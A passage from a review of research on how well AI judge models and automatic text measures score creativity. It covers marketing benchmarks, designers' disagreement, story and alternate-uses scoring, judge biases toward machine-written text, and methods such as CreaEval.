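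With so few experts, it is hard to recognise a good judge model. Under the same assumptions, even a perfect judge, which always gave the average opinion of an unlimited panel, would correlate with a single expert's ratings at only √0.24 = 0.49, because most of the variation in that expert's ratings is personal. A judge only as good as one more expert would correlate at 0.24. Against the average of eight experts, the two correlations would rise to about 0.85 and 0.41, and the difference would be much easier to see. The rank correlations for o3 were 0.16 and 0.26, so it resembled one more expert and was far from the perfect judge.

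A judge of this quality might be adequate for a benchmark that only compared averages over many sketches, because random errors would mostly cancel out and a better set of sketches would still tend to get a higher average. But averaging would not remove systematic bias. In all three runs, o3 gave higher creativity ratings than both experts. If the size of this difference depended on drawing style, a model that drew in the favored style would have an advantage however many sketches the benchmark contained.

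Using more experts would reduce the noise in the standard, but it might also show that the experts disagree partly because their tastes differ. Their average rating would then be reliable without representing any one expert's opinion.

### What a model means by original

A judge that accurately predicts a panel's ratings may still be rating a different quality from the one the panel rated. *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* (Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) examines this using written solutions to engineering problems, such as how to help people with learning impairments remember information. At least three raters with engineering training had already scored each solution for originality, and the researchers treated the combined scores as correct.

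They then analysed ratings from 72 other people with degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Each person rated up to 15 solutions for originality, explained each rating in a sentence or two, and rated three components of originality:

- uncommonness, or how few people would think of the solution
- remoteness, or how far it is from everyday ideas
- cleverness, or how insightful or witty it is

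About half of the participants first saw three example solutions with their scores. Two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, did the same tasks with and without the examples.

The models predicted the correct scores better than the people did. Without examples, the correlations were 0.60 and 0.67 for the two models and 0.44 for the people. Examples raised the models' correlations to 0.74 and 0.76, but the people's only to 0.47.

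The models hardly distinguished between the components. Participants' four ratings correlated with each other at between 0.45 and 0.67, so a participant might well call a solution clever but common. Examples made the models more accurate, but they also made the models distinguish less between the components. With examples, some correlations between a model's ratings reached 0.99, so those ratings gave nearly the same information.

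People's explanations were shorter and more varied than the models', and often began with a phrase like "I think". The models' explanations were more formulaic and sometimes mentioned cleverness or remoteness, although the prompt asked only about originality. People who saw no examples made more comparisons with other ideas than those who did, perhaps because they had to recall examples of their own.

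Laverghetta and colleagues conclude that the models' scores had more predictive validity but less construct validity. The scores predicted the experts' marks better but were worse at measuring originality as something with distinct parts. This matters for Edwards and colleagues' method, which also relies on examples, though they gave their judges examples for one quality at a time. Laverghetta and colleagues used small models that are now old, and they tried only one prompt.

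Newer judges seem to have a related problem. *VisionQ* (2026) tests 21 vision-language judges, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the output of computer vision methods. Each question names a criterion and asks which output is better on it. The judges chose the winner claimed by the methods' developers well above chance, but their choices depended far more on the images than on the criterion. The test did not cover product sketches, but a judge that largely ignores the named criterion would be poor at rating uniqueness and usefulness separately.

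*Exploring Human and Language Model Alignment in Perceived Design Similarity* (2025) argues that rating scales can easily conceal this. The study asked people which of two design sketches was more like a third, and compared their answers with similarities assigned by language models. Testers could also choose sketches that should score higher on one quality than on another. For example, a frother shaped like a trombone is uncommon but not especially clever, while an ordinary whisk with a head that snaps off for washing is fairly common but more useful. If a judge rated the frother higher on every quality, the judge's separate scores would be of little use, even if their average matched the experts'.

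## Marketing and brand work compared by professionals

The experts who rated the milk frothers had to score them from 1 to 6. In marketing and brand design, researchers more often show a professional two pieces of work and ask which is better. This question is easier to answer because two people can prefer the same campaign without agreeing on what a 4 means. With enough votes, researchers can rank the AI models that produced the work, but the ranking is hard to interpret if the professionals want different things.

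### From votes to a ranking

*Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025) used this method to compare 16 language models. The models responded to three kinds of request for 100 brands, including Nike, IKEA and Pampers. An "insight" was an observation of under ten words that could inspire a campaign, an "idea" was a campaign concept of under 50 words, and a "wild idea" was a concept too strange for a traditional agency to pitch.

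Seven industry bodies helped recruit the 678 volunteer voters, who made 11,012 comparisons. Strategists and planners formed the largest group, and most voters came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. A few did not work in the industry, but leaving them out hardly changed the ranking. For each comparison, voters saw a brand, a request and two anonymous responses in random order. They could choose either response, call them too similar or skip the pair. Voters received no definition of creativity.

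Bhat and colleagues turned the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that each AI model has a single strength, θ, and that the chance of model i beating model j depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θi − θj))

If two models have equal strengths, each has a 1/2 chance of winning a vote between them. A program looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. If there were only two models and one had won 75 of 100 votes, the gap between their strengths would be ln(75/25) = 1.10. With 16 models, the formula can also compare two that voters rarely saw together, because voters compared both with the other models.

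DeepSeek Chat ranked first of the 16 models with a strength of 0.18, and the last model had −0.27. That gap of 0.45 gives the first model a 61% chance of beating the last, from 1 / (1 + e^−0.45), compared with 50% for two identical models. All 16 models are now out of date, so their order matters less than how close their strengths were.

### What one score hides

A small gap may mean that voters hardly noticed a difference, or that they noticed a big one and disagreed about which side was better. Suppose three voters rank models A, B and C, and each voter stands for a group of colleagues with the same taste:

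| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cleo | C | A | B |

A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C by two to one, and C beats A by two to one. Each model has three wins and three losses, so Bradley-Terry gives them equal strengths and predicts a 50% chance of winning in every pairing. Every voter has a clear favourite, and A would be the worst choice for Ben's group, but anyone reading the leaderboard would conclude that it doesn't matter which model an agency uses.

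Bhat and colleagues found mild signs of such groups. American voters put OpenAI's o3 first, whereas Australian and British voters preferred DeepSeek Chat and ranked o3 lower. The differences were small, and some may be due to chance.

### Judge models against the voters

The researchers then gave the same pairs to three judge models: GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judges saw every pair in both orders, to correct for position bias, and worked under three prompts. One asked for unique, unexpected and unforgettable ideas, one asked for surprise, and one used criteria adapted from EQ-Bench, another AI benchmark. The table shows the rank correlations between the judges' rankings of the AI models and the human ranking, from the lowest of the three judges to the highest.

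| Request | Strategist prompt | Surprise prompt | EQ-Bench prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 0.32–0.48 | 0.25–0.36 | 0.24–0.35 |
| Wild ideas | 0.34–0.60 | 0.27–0.60 | 0.30–0.63 |
| Insights | 0.13–0.31 | 0.04–0.32 | 0.14–0.52 |

The 27 correlations average 0.34. The EQ-Bench prompt had the highest average, although it covers plot and characters, which 50-word campaign ideas barely have. Bhat and colleagues conclude that judge models can serve at most as a coarse filter and should not be used to rank creative work.

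That advice is sensible, but the judges' shortfall is partly due to uncertainty in the human ranking. If the votes were spread evenly, each AI model took part in about 460 comparisons per kind of request. The standard error of its win rate would then be √(0.25 / 460), or 2.3 percentage points, while most head-to-head win rates were between 45% and 55%. A second panel of professionals would probably have ranked the models in the middle differently. Splitting the voters into two halves and correlating their rankings would have shown how well any judge could do, but the paper reports no such check.

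Springboards, the company behind the study, also says in its *creativity benchmark* that the judges were 5 to 10 times more confident than people, presumably meaning that their votes produced much wider gaps between the models. This isn't necessarily overconfidence, because one judge has one set of preferences and so votes mostly consistently, whereas the tastes of 678 people partly cancel out, as Ana's, Ben's and Cleo's did. Comparing a judge with one person at a time would be fairer.

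Standard creativity tests did no better. The AI models did tasks adapted from Torrance's tests, such as listing uses for a bicycle inner tube, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5. These scores' correlations with the marketing ranking ranged from −0.10 to 0.33. The two highest were both for originality, at 0.33 for listing uses and improvements and 0.32 for practical inventions. Fluency scores did not separate the models on the listing task, because nearly all of them got full marks. Bhat and colleagues say the tests transfer only partially, but even that overstates the evidence, since with 16 models a correlation of 0.33 could easily be chance. Human scorers might have found a stronger link than GPT-4o did.

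The benchmark automated one useful measurement, the variety of a model's ideas. Each model answered the same request ten times. A program then converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculated how far apart the lists were. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were among the most varied, yet voters ranked it low on ideas, so measuring variety can't replace judging quality.

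### What professionals agree on

In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which parts of their judgement professionals share when they evaluate creative work. They recruited 28 evaluators from Contra, a network of independent creative professionals where most of the authors work. The work came from five fields: website landing pages, desktop apps, ad images, brand images and product videos. In each field, four AI models produced early ideas, mockups and final refinements.

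For each prompt, an evaluator compared all six pairs of outputs, with no ties allowed, and explained the choices in writing. The evaluator then rated each output from 1 to 5 on prompt adherence (how faithfully it follows the request), usability (whether a professional could realistically use it) and visual appeal (how interesting, cohesive and polished it looks).

The paper reports 5,940 comparisons, 5,940 ratings and 3,675 written responses, about 15,000 judgements in all. The total may include each comparison twice. At 12 ratings per set of four outputs, 5,940 ratings imply 495 sets. Each set has six pairs to compare, which gives 2,970 comparisons, half the stated number. The released data contain 3,174 comparisons.

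Evaluators agreed well about faults that anyone could check, such as illegible text or a broken visual hierarchy (the order in which a layout draws the eye). Once all the outputs were competent, they increasingly chose by personal taste. Hopkins and colleagues write that agreement was consistently higher on prompt adherence than on visual appeal, but they give no figure for either criterion. They do give figures for some fields and stages, using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all raters produce the same ranking:

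| Field | Early ideas | Mockups | Refinements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad images | 0.345 | 0.436 | 0.549 |
| Landing pages | 0.484 | 0.293 | 0.333 |

These figures show less agreement than they seem to, because five people ranking at random would average a W of 0.2. If the researchers calculated W for one prompt at a time, the average rank correlation between two of the five evaluators is (5W − 1) / 4, which gives 0.44 for refined ad images and 0.12 for landing page mockups. Evaluators probably agreed more on ad images at the refinement stage because they had begun to look for faults that are easier to check. Typography accounted for 3% of their comments on early ideas and about 34% on refinements.

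Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, provide the missing figures for separate criteria. Two groups of five designers, also from Contra, ranked images from four AI models on 80 prompts per criterion. Their rank correlations translate into the share of image pairs on which two designers made the same choice:

| Criterion | Same choice |
|---|---|
| The requested text appears correctly | 61% |
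| Elements are where the prompt placed them | 59% |
| Mood and tone | 57% |
| Quality of the typography | 56% |
| Colour harmony | 55% |

Random choices would match 50% of the time. Designers agreed more about what they could check against the prompt, but they still disagreed on almost four pairs in ten. The forced choice probably explains some of the disagreement, since a designer had to prefer one image even if all the text in both was spelled correctly.

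Zhu and colleagues also tested nine existing judge and scoring models, and the best matched the majority of the five designers on 54% of pairs. They compare this with 74% for a single designer, but that designer's own vote counted towards the majority, so even people choosing at random would score 69%. Based on the published vote splits, a designer would match the majority of the other four on only about 60% of pairs, counting ties as half. A small model they trained on the designers' choices reached 61%, so it predicted the panel's majority about as well as another designer would.

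### Taste or noise

Hopkins and colleagues argue that AI benchmarks are wrong to treat all disagreement between evaluators as error. One evaluator called an ad image "editorial and stylish", while another thought it looked cheap, and the image's scores for visual appeal ranged from 1 to 4. The researchers want benchmarks to keep such differences in the results, separate from the points on which professionals agree. A developer could then train a model to produce legible text every time but let the user choose the style.

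*DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025) found some evidence that designers disagree partly because their tastes differ. Twenty designers compared the same 600 pairs of app screens, and any two of them agreed on 62% of the pairs on average, with a kappa of 0.25. Their written reasons showed that some preferred calm layouts and others dense ones, or light themes and dark ones. A model trained on one designer's choices predicted that designer's other choices 60.2% of the time, while a model trained on all 20 designers' choices did so 57.5% of the time, despite having 20 times as much data. If the disagreements were pure noise, the model with more data should have been more accurate. But the gap is less than three points, which is weak evidence about how much of the disagreement is taste.

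The rest of the disagreement could come from vague instructions, fatigue or uneven expertise, and there is no reason to preserve it in a benchmark. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classes disagreement due to inattention or unclear guidelines as noise, which better methods can reduce. Zhu and colleagues' data shows signs of such noise. When designers flagged details that the AI had invented, one reported major problems in 3% of images and another in 26%, so they probably understood "major" differently. Fatigue may also have played a part, since each designer spent 13 to 16 hours on the work within a week. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) describes how people labelling political text slipped into autopilot in later batches, which increased disagreement across all the labels.

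Zhu and colleagues tried to rule out groups with opposing tastes by looking for voting cycles like the one among Ana, Ben and Cleo. Random voting would produce a cycle on 21% of prompts, but the designers produced one on only 6% to 15%, depending on the criterion. The researchers conclude that the designers share a weak common ranking, with individual noise. This doesn't follow, because many divided panels produce no cycles. If three designers rank four images A, B, C, D and two rank them D, C, B, A, every majority vote matches the first three designers' ranking, so there is no cycle. The test also counts a designer's lasting personal taste as noise.

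Repeat ratings would help to separate differences in taste from inconsistency in each person's judgments. Suppose a designer judges the same pairs again a few weeks later, having forgotten the first answers. If the designer repeats 90% of the choices but agrees with colleagues on only 62%, most of the disagreement reflects stable differences between people. If the designer repeats only 65%, taste explains little of the disagreement.

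In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) had 95 women rate 100 abstract artworks twice, a week apart. A participant's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.71 on average, while the correlation between different participants was only about 0.2. Among those who rated by their own taste, private taste explained 46.5% of the variation, shared taste 15.9% and random error 22.6%. Disagreement about abstract art therefore came mostly from stable differences in taste rather than random error, at least among these participants, who were not art experts. For photographs of faces, shared taste explained more of the variation than private taste.

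People are not always so consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. When their first preference had been slight, the figure was only 59%. Neither study involved commercial design, so they can't establish how much of the designers' disagreement reflects taste rather than inconsistency. Hopkins and colleagues report no repeat ratings, and Peng and colleagues had each designer judge each pair only once.

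Repeat ratings would expose fatigue and carelessness, but not consistent errors. An evaluator who misunderstands "usability" will probably misunderstand it again next month, and a designer who can't recognise poor typography will miss it both times, so their errors would look like stable taste. The written reasons could help distinguish the two, since somebody can check a claim like "the logo is missing" but not a preference like "too dark for my liking".

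## Short stories and unusual uses for objects

Text is easier to measure than an image because a program can count words, search for them on the web and calculate how closely they are related. Researchers have used such measures to score creativity in short stories and in the alternate uses task, where people think of unusual uses for a common object. These measures need little computing power, but they mostly detect unusual wording, which a dull idea can also have. Judge models can assess the idea itself, but writing style also affects their scores, often raising them for text that other models wrote.

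### What the text measures compute

Semantic distance measures how unrelated two pieces of text are in meaning. As in the marketing benchmark's measure of variety, software turns each piece into a list of numbers. It then treats the lists as directions in space and calculates

distance = 1 − cos(angle between the two directions)

*The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of using a shovel to "fling tennis balls for a dog to chase". The angle between the vectors for "shovel" and this answer is 68 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.37, so the semantic distance is 1 − 0.37 = 0.63. A larger distance is treated as a sign of originality, based on the theory that original ideas connect remote concepts. But "use the shovel as a Tuesday" also connects remote concepts, and it would probably score well despite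 being nonsense.

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The model gives a probability p to each of the text's N tokens (words or parts of words), based on the tokens before it:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

If a language model gave every token in a text a 1 in 10 chance, the text's perplexity would be 10. A clever twist can raise perplexity, but so can spelling mistakes or scrambled word order. "Letter the Tuesday she on posted" would have a much higher perplexity than "She posted the letter on Tuesday" without being more creative.

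The Creativity Index measures how little of a text's wording already exists on the web. For a given length L, a program finds the share of words that don't belong to any matching sequence of L or more words in a huge collection of web text. It adds up or averages the shares for several lengths, often 5 to 12. Suppose a 20-word sentence begins "Once upon a time there lived", and those six words are its only match. For L = 5 and L = 6, 14 of the 20 words are new, a share of 0.7. For L = 7 to 12, the match is too short to count, so the share is 1. The average is (2 × 0.7 + 6 × 1) / 8 = 0.925. An unremarkable sentence such as "Mrs Pellingbrook bought eleven turnips from the greengrocer on Quarrow Lane" would probably score close to the maximum, simply because nobody has written it before.

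Syntactic templates are recurring patterns of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that plots by language models often used one such pattern to announce a twist, as in "her life takes a turn when she meets". A text scores as more creative if it contains fewer common patterns, or if a file-compression program can't shrink its sequence of parts of speech much. "Rain fell. Did Tom mind? Not really, since, having brought an umbrella, he simply walked home" would score well because its sentences all have different structures, while a good poem with a refrain would score badly because it repeats the same ones.

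### The measures on creative and uncreative examples

Lu and colleagues tested the four most widely used kinds of score: perplexity, the Creativity Index, syntactic templates and judge models. They collected texts that people would consider creative or uncreative and checked whether each score differed between the two groups. One test compared 150 plots by people with 150 by language models. Another compared conventional and unconventional ways of using household objects to solve a practical problem.

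| Score | Human plots | Model plots | Unconventional solutions | Conventional solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity Index (higher is better) | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Perplexity (higher is better) | 7.03 | 7.36 | 13.98 | 14.11 |
| Texts with a common template (lower is better) | 77.3% | 96.7% | 38.7% | 31.9% |
| Judge model, 1 to 5 (higher is better) | 2.69 | 2.02 | 3.02 | 2.60 |

Perplexity was slightly higher for the uncreative texts in both tests, though the differences were tiny compared with the spread within each group. The Creativity Index and the templates worked for plots but not for solutions. This may be because the researchers had labelled every human plot creative and every model plot uncreative, so a score could succeed just by reflecting differences between human and model writing. They had rephrased both the creative and uncreative solutions in a consistent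 style, which would remove many of the clues to authorship.

The Creativity Index also depends on which lengths the tester includes. With one web collection, Lu and colleagues found a gap of 0.18 between human and model plots when they used only L = 5, but 0.05 when they used L = 5 to 11. The gap shrinks because hardly anything matches at longer lengths, as in the "Once upon a time" sentence, so nearly every text gets a share close to 1.

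The judge model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was the only scorer that scored the creative texts higher in both tests. But only 3 of the 150 human plots, and none of the model plots, got the marks the researchers required to count a plot as creative, which were at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. The judge's marks were therefore more useful for ranking the two groups than for setting a pass mark. Judge models were also inconsistent. In the problem-solving test, about a fifth of the verdicts contradicted each other when the question changed from whether a solution was conventional to whether it was unconventional.

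*Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) provides more direct evidence against measuring creativity by counting new word sequences. Expert writers read human and AI text closely and made 8,618 annotations, judging whether expressions were novel, made sense and suited their context. Expressions with newer wording were more likely to be judged creative, but even in the quarter with the newest wording, the experts judged only about 9% to be creative. In a separate dataset, novelty ratings from judge models matched expert writers' preferences better than a measure based on word sequences.

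### Sixty models and sixty people

In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025) had 60 models and 60 British adults write stories of up to five sentences. Each story had to include three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", and avoid the obvious plot. Removing unusable stories left 431.

Human stories scored higher than the models' stories on automatic measures of novelty, surprise and diversity. The models wrote longer sentences and used a more varied vocabulary, but their stories resembled one another. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the models' stories, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human ones.

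The researchers then collected ratings from two graduate psychology students with creative writing experience (the "experts"), 96 members of the public, and three judge models: Claude, Gemini and GPT-4. These are the average creativity ratings out of 5:

| Raters | Human stories | Model stories |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| Non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| Judge models | 2.41 | 4.26 |

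Experts rated originality at 3.96 for people and 2.70 for models, almost the same gap as for creativity. Non-experts and judge models gave higher ratings to stories that used more distinct words, but the experts' ratings did not depend on this. Non-experts said they recognised AI stories by their wordiness, pointless adjectives and lack of depth, yet they rated those stories as more creative.

A judge model whose ratings perfectly matched the public's would therefore have ranked the two groups of writers in the opposite order from the experts. But two students are a small panel, and they guessed the author correctly 94% of the time. They may have rated the models' stories low because the stories were full of clichés, or because they disliked stories they thought were AI-written.

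The novelty measure also has an odd property. It calculates how far apart a story's main words are in meaning, on average, and compares this with the figure for all the stories:

novelty = 2 × |distance within this story − distance within all stories|

The vertical bars remove the minus sign, so a story with unusually closely related words can score as high as one with unusually remote words. If the overall figure were 0.8, stories with 0.6 and 1.0 would both get 0.4. A story that mentioned only stamps, envelopes, postmen and letterboxes could therefore count as novel. In the researchers' statistical model, this measure did not predict the experts' creativity ratings.

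### Why a later study found almost no correlation

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi reported much worse results for automatic measures. They took 100 stories from a Reddit writing forum and had five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write another 100. Volunteers rated the stories on 11 qualities, such as originality, surprise and overall creativity.

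Most correlations between the automatic measures and the human ratings were between −0.2 and 0.2. The Creativity Index had a correlation of 0.07 with the human ratings of creativity. The highest, 0.29, was between repetitive sentence structure and elaboration, so the volunteers tended to rate stories with more repetitive grammar as slightly more detailed.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In the 2025 study, experts rated human stories much higher than model stories, so any measure that could tell the two apart would appear to work. A program that gave every human story a 1 and every model story a 0 could not tell a good human story from a bad one. Yet its scores would correlate at about 0.68 with the experts' creativity ratings, based on the published averages and spreads and assuming equal numbers of stories. In the 2026 study, volunteers rated the two groups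 almost equally for creativity (3.16 for people and 3.27 for models), so the same program's scores would have a correlation of about −0.06 with their ratings.

The two studies also used different measures. In the 2025 study, only semantic diversity, a story's average distance from the other stories prompted with the same three words, strongly predicted the experts' ratings. Tutone and colleagues had no comparable measure, because their stories all had different prompts and they assessed each one alone or against web text. Distance from other stories may therefore still be useful. But like Torrance's rarity scores, it depends on which stories are being compared, and about half of those in the 2025 study were written by models and resembled each other.

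Translation may have weakened the correlations in the 2026 study. About 91% of the volunteers were native Italian speakers, and each story was available in English and Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who read them in Italian was rating different words from those in the original, and the translation may have made them sound more like AI. Using stories from Reddit could also have affected the Creativity Index, because any that were already in the web collection would have been counted as copies of themselves.

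The human ratings were also noisy, because each story had only 2.2 ratings on average, from a mixed group of 115 people. If two volunteers' ratings typically correlated at 0.2, the average of 2.2 ratings would have a reliability of about 0.35 by the Spearman-Brown formula. Even a perfect measure would correlate with that average at only √0.35, or about 0.6, and a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.3. Noise can therefore explain part of the shortfall, but probably not a correlation as low as 0.07.

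### A preference for machine-written stories

The two studies agree more closely about judge models. The judge in the 2026 study, Llama 3.3 70B, gave all 100 model stories full marks for creativity and originality, so its scores are useless for comparing models. Human stories scored only slightly lower, with averages of 4.90 and 4.68. Among the human stories, the judge's ratings correlated only weakly with the volunteers' (Kendall's rank correlation was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise).

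Llama favoured machine-written text. Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output, but Llama had not written any of the stories. This bias is a problem even when testers choose a judge from a different company, because the models they are testing may share the style that the judge favours.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception to this preference, giving higher marks to the human plots in Lu and colleagues' test. Those plots included synopses from film websites, so the human material may have been better. A synopsis also leaves less room for ornate prose, which may have reduced the models' advantage.

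### The same ideas in a plainer style

The alternate uses task works well for separating style from ideas because an idea can fit into a few words. In *AI is Misled by GenAI*, Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban compared answers from seven models with those of 30 people. They scored the models' answers as written and again after making them less verbose while keeping the core ideas. Two of the four automatic scorers measured semantic distance. The other two, OCSAI and CLAUS, were language models trained on thousands of human-rated answers.

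The researchers measured the gap in originality with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. The median gap was 1.46 in the models' favour before the rewording and 0.80 after it. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen model score would beat a randomly chosen human score 85% of the time before the rewording and 71% after it. So nearly half of the models' lead came from how they expressed their ideas.

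The models' remaining lead could come from more original ideas, or from style that the rewording didn't remove. Their answers were also less varied than the people's, though the gap fell from 0.85 to 0.57.

Domanti and colleagues followed this up in April 2026 with a study of 4,813 uses for a shoe or a fork, suggested by 81 Italian students and GPT-4o. They reduced each answer to its core idea. For example, an answer that named a "Portable Zen Garden" and then described its sand, pebbles and toothpick rake would become just "Portable Zen Garden". The scorers were OCSAI, CLAUS and GPT-4o itself.

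With full answers, all three scorers rated GPT-4o above both the more creative and the less creative half of the students. With core ideas only, all three put the more creative students first, although OCSAI's difference was not quite statistically significant. This comparison is generous to people, because each scorer's own marks determined which students counted as more creative. The midpoint of the two halves gives a fairer, if approximate, comparison:

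| Scorer | GPT-4o, full answer | Students, full answer | GPT-4o, core idea | Students, core idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCSAI | 2.87 | 2.66 | 2.77 | 2.63 |
| CLAUS | 3.31 | 3.03 | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| GPT-4o | 3.49 | 2.72 | 2.06 | 2.41 |

In this comparison, GPT-4o's lead reversed only when GPT-4o was the scorer. It disappeared with CLAUS and shrank slightly with OCSAI. The score GPT-4o gave its own ideas fell by 1.43 points, but bias may not explain the whole drop. The toothpick rake is partly style, but it is also part of the idea, and a scorer given only "Portable Zen Garden" may not have enough information to identify what the shoe is for.

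Human raters scored only the full answers, so there is no human standard for the versions shortened to their core ideas. The scores for the full answers were not very informative either, because although the two trained raters agreed closely, 94% of their scores were 2 out of 5. That left little difference between good and bad answers for a machine to reproduce.

### Judges that did not favour their own answers

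*Do LLMs Agree on the Creativity Evaluation of Alternative Uses?*, by Al Rabeyah, Góes and colleagues, found that models did not favor their own answers. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash each wrote 15 uses for each of five objects, with five uses meant to be common, five creative and five highly creative. All four models then judged all 300 answers. When they scored all the answers for an object at once, they gave Claude's highly creative uses an average of 4.83 out of 5, compared with 3.30 for GPT-4's. These averages differed little between judges, so GPT-4 evidently rated Claude's answers above its own.

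The judges' rankings also correlated strongly (0.77 to 0.97) with an "oracle", a ranking that the researchers treated as correct. The researchers built the oracle without human ratings, by assuming that answers to the "highly creative" prompt were better than answers to the "creative" prompt, and that both were better than the common uses. One of the supposedly highly creative uses for a cotton swab was making surgical sutures, which an expert might reject.

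The test was easier than scoring individual answers in two other ways. Al Rabeyah and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of five before calculating the correlations, which removed much of the noise. The prompt for highly creative uses also contained nearly the same definition of creativity as the judging prompt, so the judges scored the answers on nearly the same criteria used to generate them.

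The prompts asked for five-word answers with no adjectives, so the models had little opportunity to show a distinctive style. The lack of self-preference under these conditions fits the results of the rewording experiments. But every answer came from a model, so the test could not show whether the judges would prefer a model's answer to a person's.

### Novelty ahead of usefulness

Even a judge model with no bias towards machine-written text may judge creativity by different standards from the people it replaces. In July 2026, Lyu, Kim and colleagues, in *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, asked six models to rate the importance of 26 standards that people use to judge creative ideas. On average, the models rated 17 of them important. These included all the novelty standards, which took most of the top places, but only some of the usefulness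 standards.

The standards a model identifies as important may not determine its scores, so the researchers also had the models rate 1,103 ideas from 293 people. The models' average ratings correlated at 0.50 with those of three trained evaluators. Correlations for individual models ranged from 0.41 to 0.52, and models that had identified more standards as important tended to agree better with the evaluators. There were only six models, so this pattern could have other causes.

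A third experiment used descriptions of 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Adding a sentence about a product's context, such as its brand or how fashionable it was, raised people's creativity ratings by 0.18 points on average but barely changed the models' ratings. Lyu and colleagues suggest that this could be an advantage when reviewers should ignore a proposer's reputation. A famous brand name probably shouldn't raise a benchmark score either. Giving too little weight to usefulness is a more serious problem, because it could reward strange ideas that don't work.

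A tester could ask the judge for separate novelty and usefulness scores and combine them with a formula such as Kim and Runco's, instead of letting the judge weight them. That would have made little difference in the 2025 story study, where the judge models' ratings for creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness correlated with each other at 0.92 to 0.99.

### Separating analysis from judging

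*Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) presents CreaEval, a method that scores answers with two language models. The first reads the answer and writes notes on it under each criterion. The second assigns marks using those notes and a rubric, without seeing the original answer. For long tasks, the first model analyses one step at a time and keeps a summary of the earlier steps.

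The main test used 200 responses to imagined future problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean. Each response identified challenges, proposed and ranked solutions, and developed an action plan. Two people had scored all of them, with a reliability of 0.84. Wang and colleagues also tried CreaEval on the alternate uses task and on short stories. The table shows the agreement with human scores as weighted kappa:

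| Task | Direct judge | Best other method | CreaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future problems, all criteria | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Alternate uses, originality | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Stories, originality | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The gains over a direct judge are large, but the gains in originality over the best other method are much smaller. For the alternate uses task, the best other method was a small model trained on human scores, and for stories it was a judge given human-written stories for comparison.

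CreaEval did best on the parts of the future problems that are easiest to check. Its kappa was 0.94 for whether a response had applied its own ranking criteria correctly, but only 0.44 for how humane the action plan was. For originality, kappa was 0.67 for the challenges and 0.70 for the solutions.

Separating the analysis from the marking seems to matter, since when a single model did both, kappa on the future problems was 0.21, slightly worse than for a direct judge. But the first model also does some of the judging. In one example, its notes described a problem as minor and of low importance, which makes a low mark from the second model almost inevitable. Four different models reached nearly the same agreement with people when they marked from the notes, but this is only limited reassurance because they all read the same notes and would repeat any mistake in them.

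CreaEval reduced the tendency to give high marks to everything, but had little effect on length bias. The correlation between the length of an action plan and its mark for detail fell by only about 6% compared with the direct judge. The method also took nearly six times as long, with a median of 173 seconds per response instead of 30.

Notes in a uniform style might also reduce the preference for machine-written text, as rewording did in the alternate uses task, though Wang and colleagues did not test for authorship bias. With fiction, however, a judge that reads only notes can't give credit for a joke that depends on its exact wording, or for beautiful writing in a story with an ordinary plot.

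## Research questions, ideas and results

Developers often just have a judge model rate the novelty of a research idea, because a search of earlier work can miss an old idea in new words and an experiment can take months. Research ideas should still be easier to score than short stories, since most of the relevant earlier work is in print, where a program can search it, and an experiment or a proof can eventually show whether an idea is right.

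### Questions reconstructed from papers

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) tested LLM judges on research questions instead of complete ideas. A question such as "How can a robot learn to fold cloth it has never seen?" does not specify a method, so a grader can consider its novelty without also deciding whether a method would work.

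The benchmark RQ-Bench contains 1,434 research questions from 746 recent computer science papers, each among the most cited tenth of its subfield. Papers often don't state their question explicitly, so language models reconstructed it. The models identified the earlier work that had influenced each paper, listed the gaps in that work that the paper addressed, and wrote a question connecting the two. People checked 50 of these questions and agreed in every case that the paper addressed the question.

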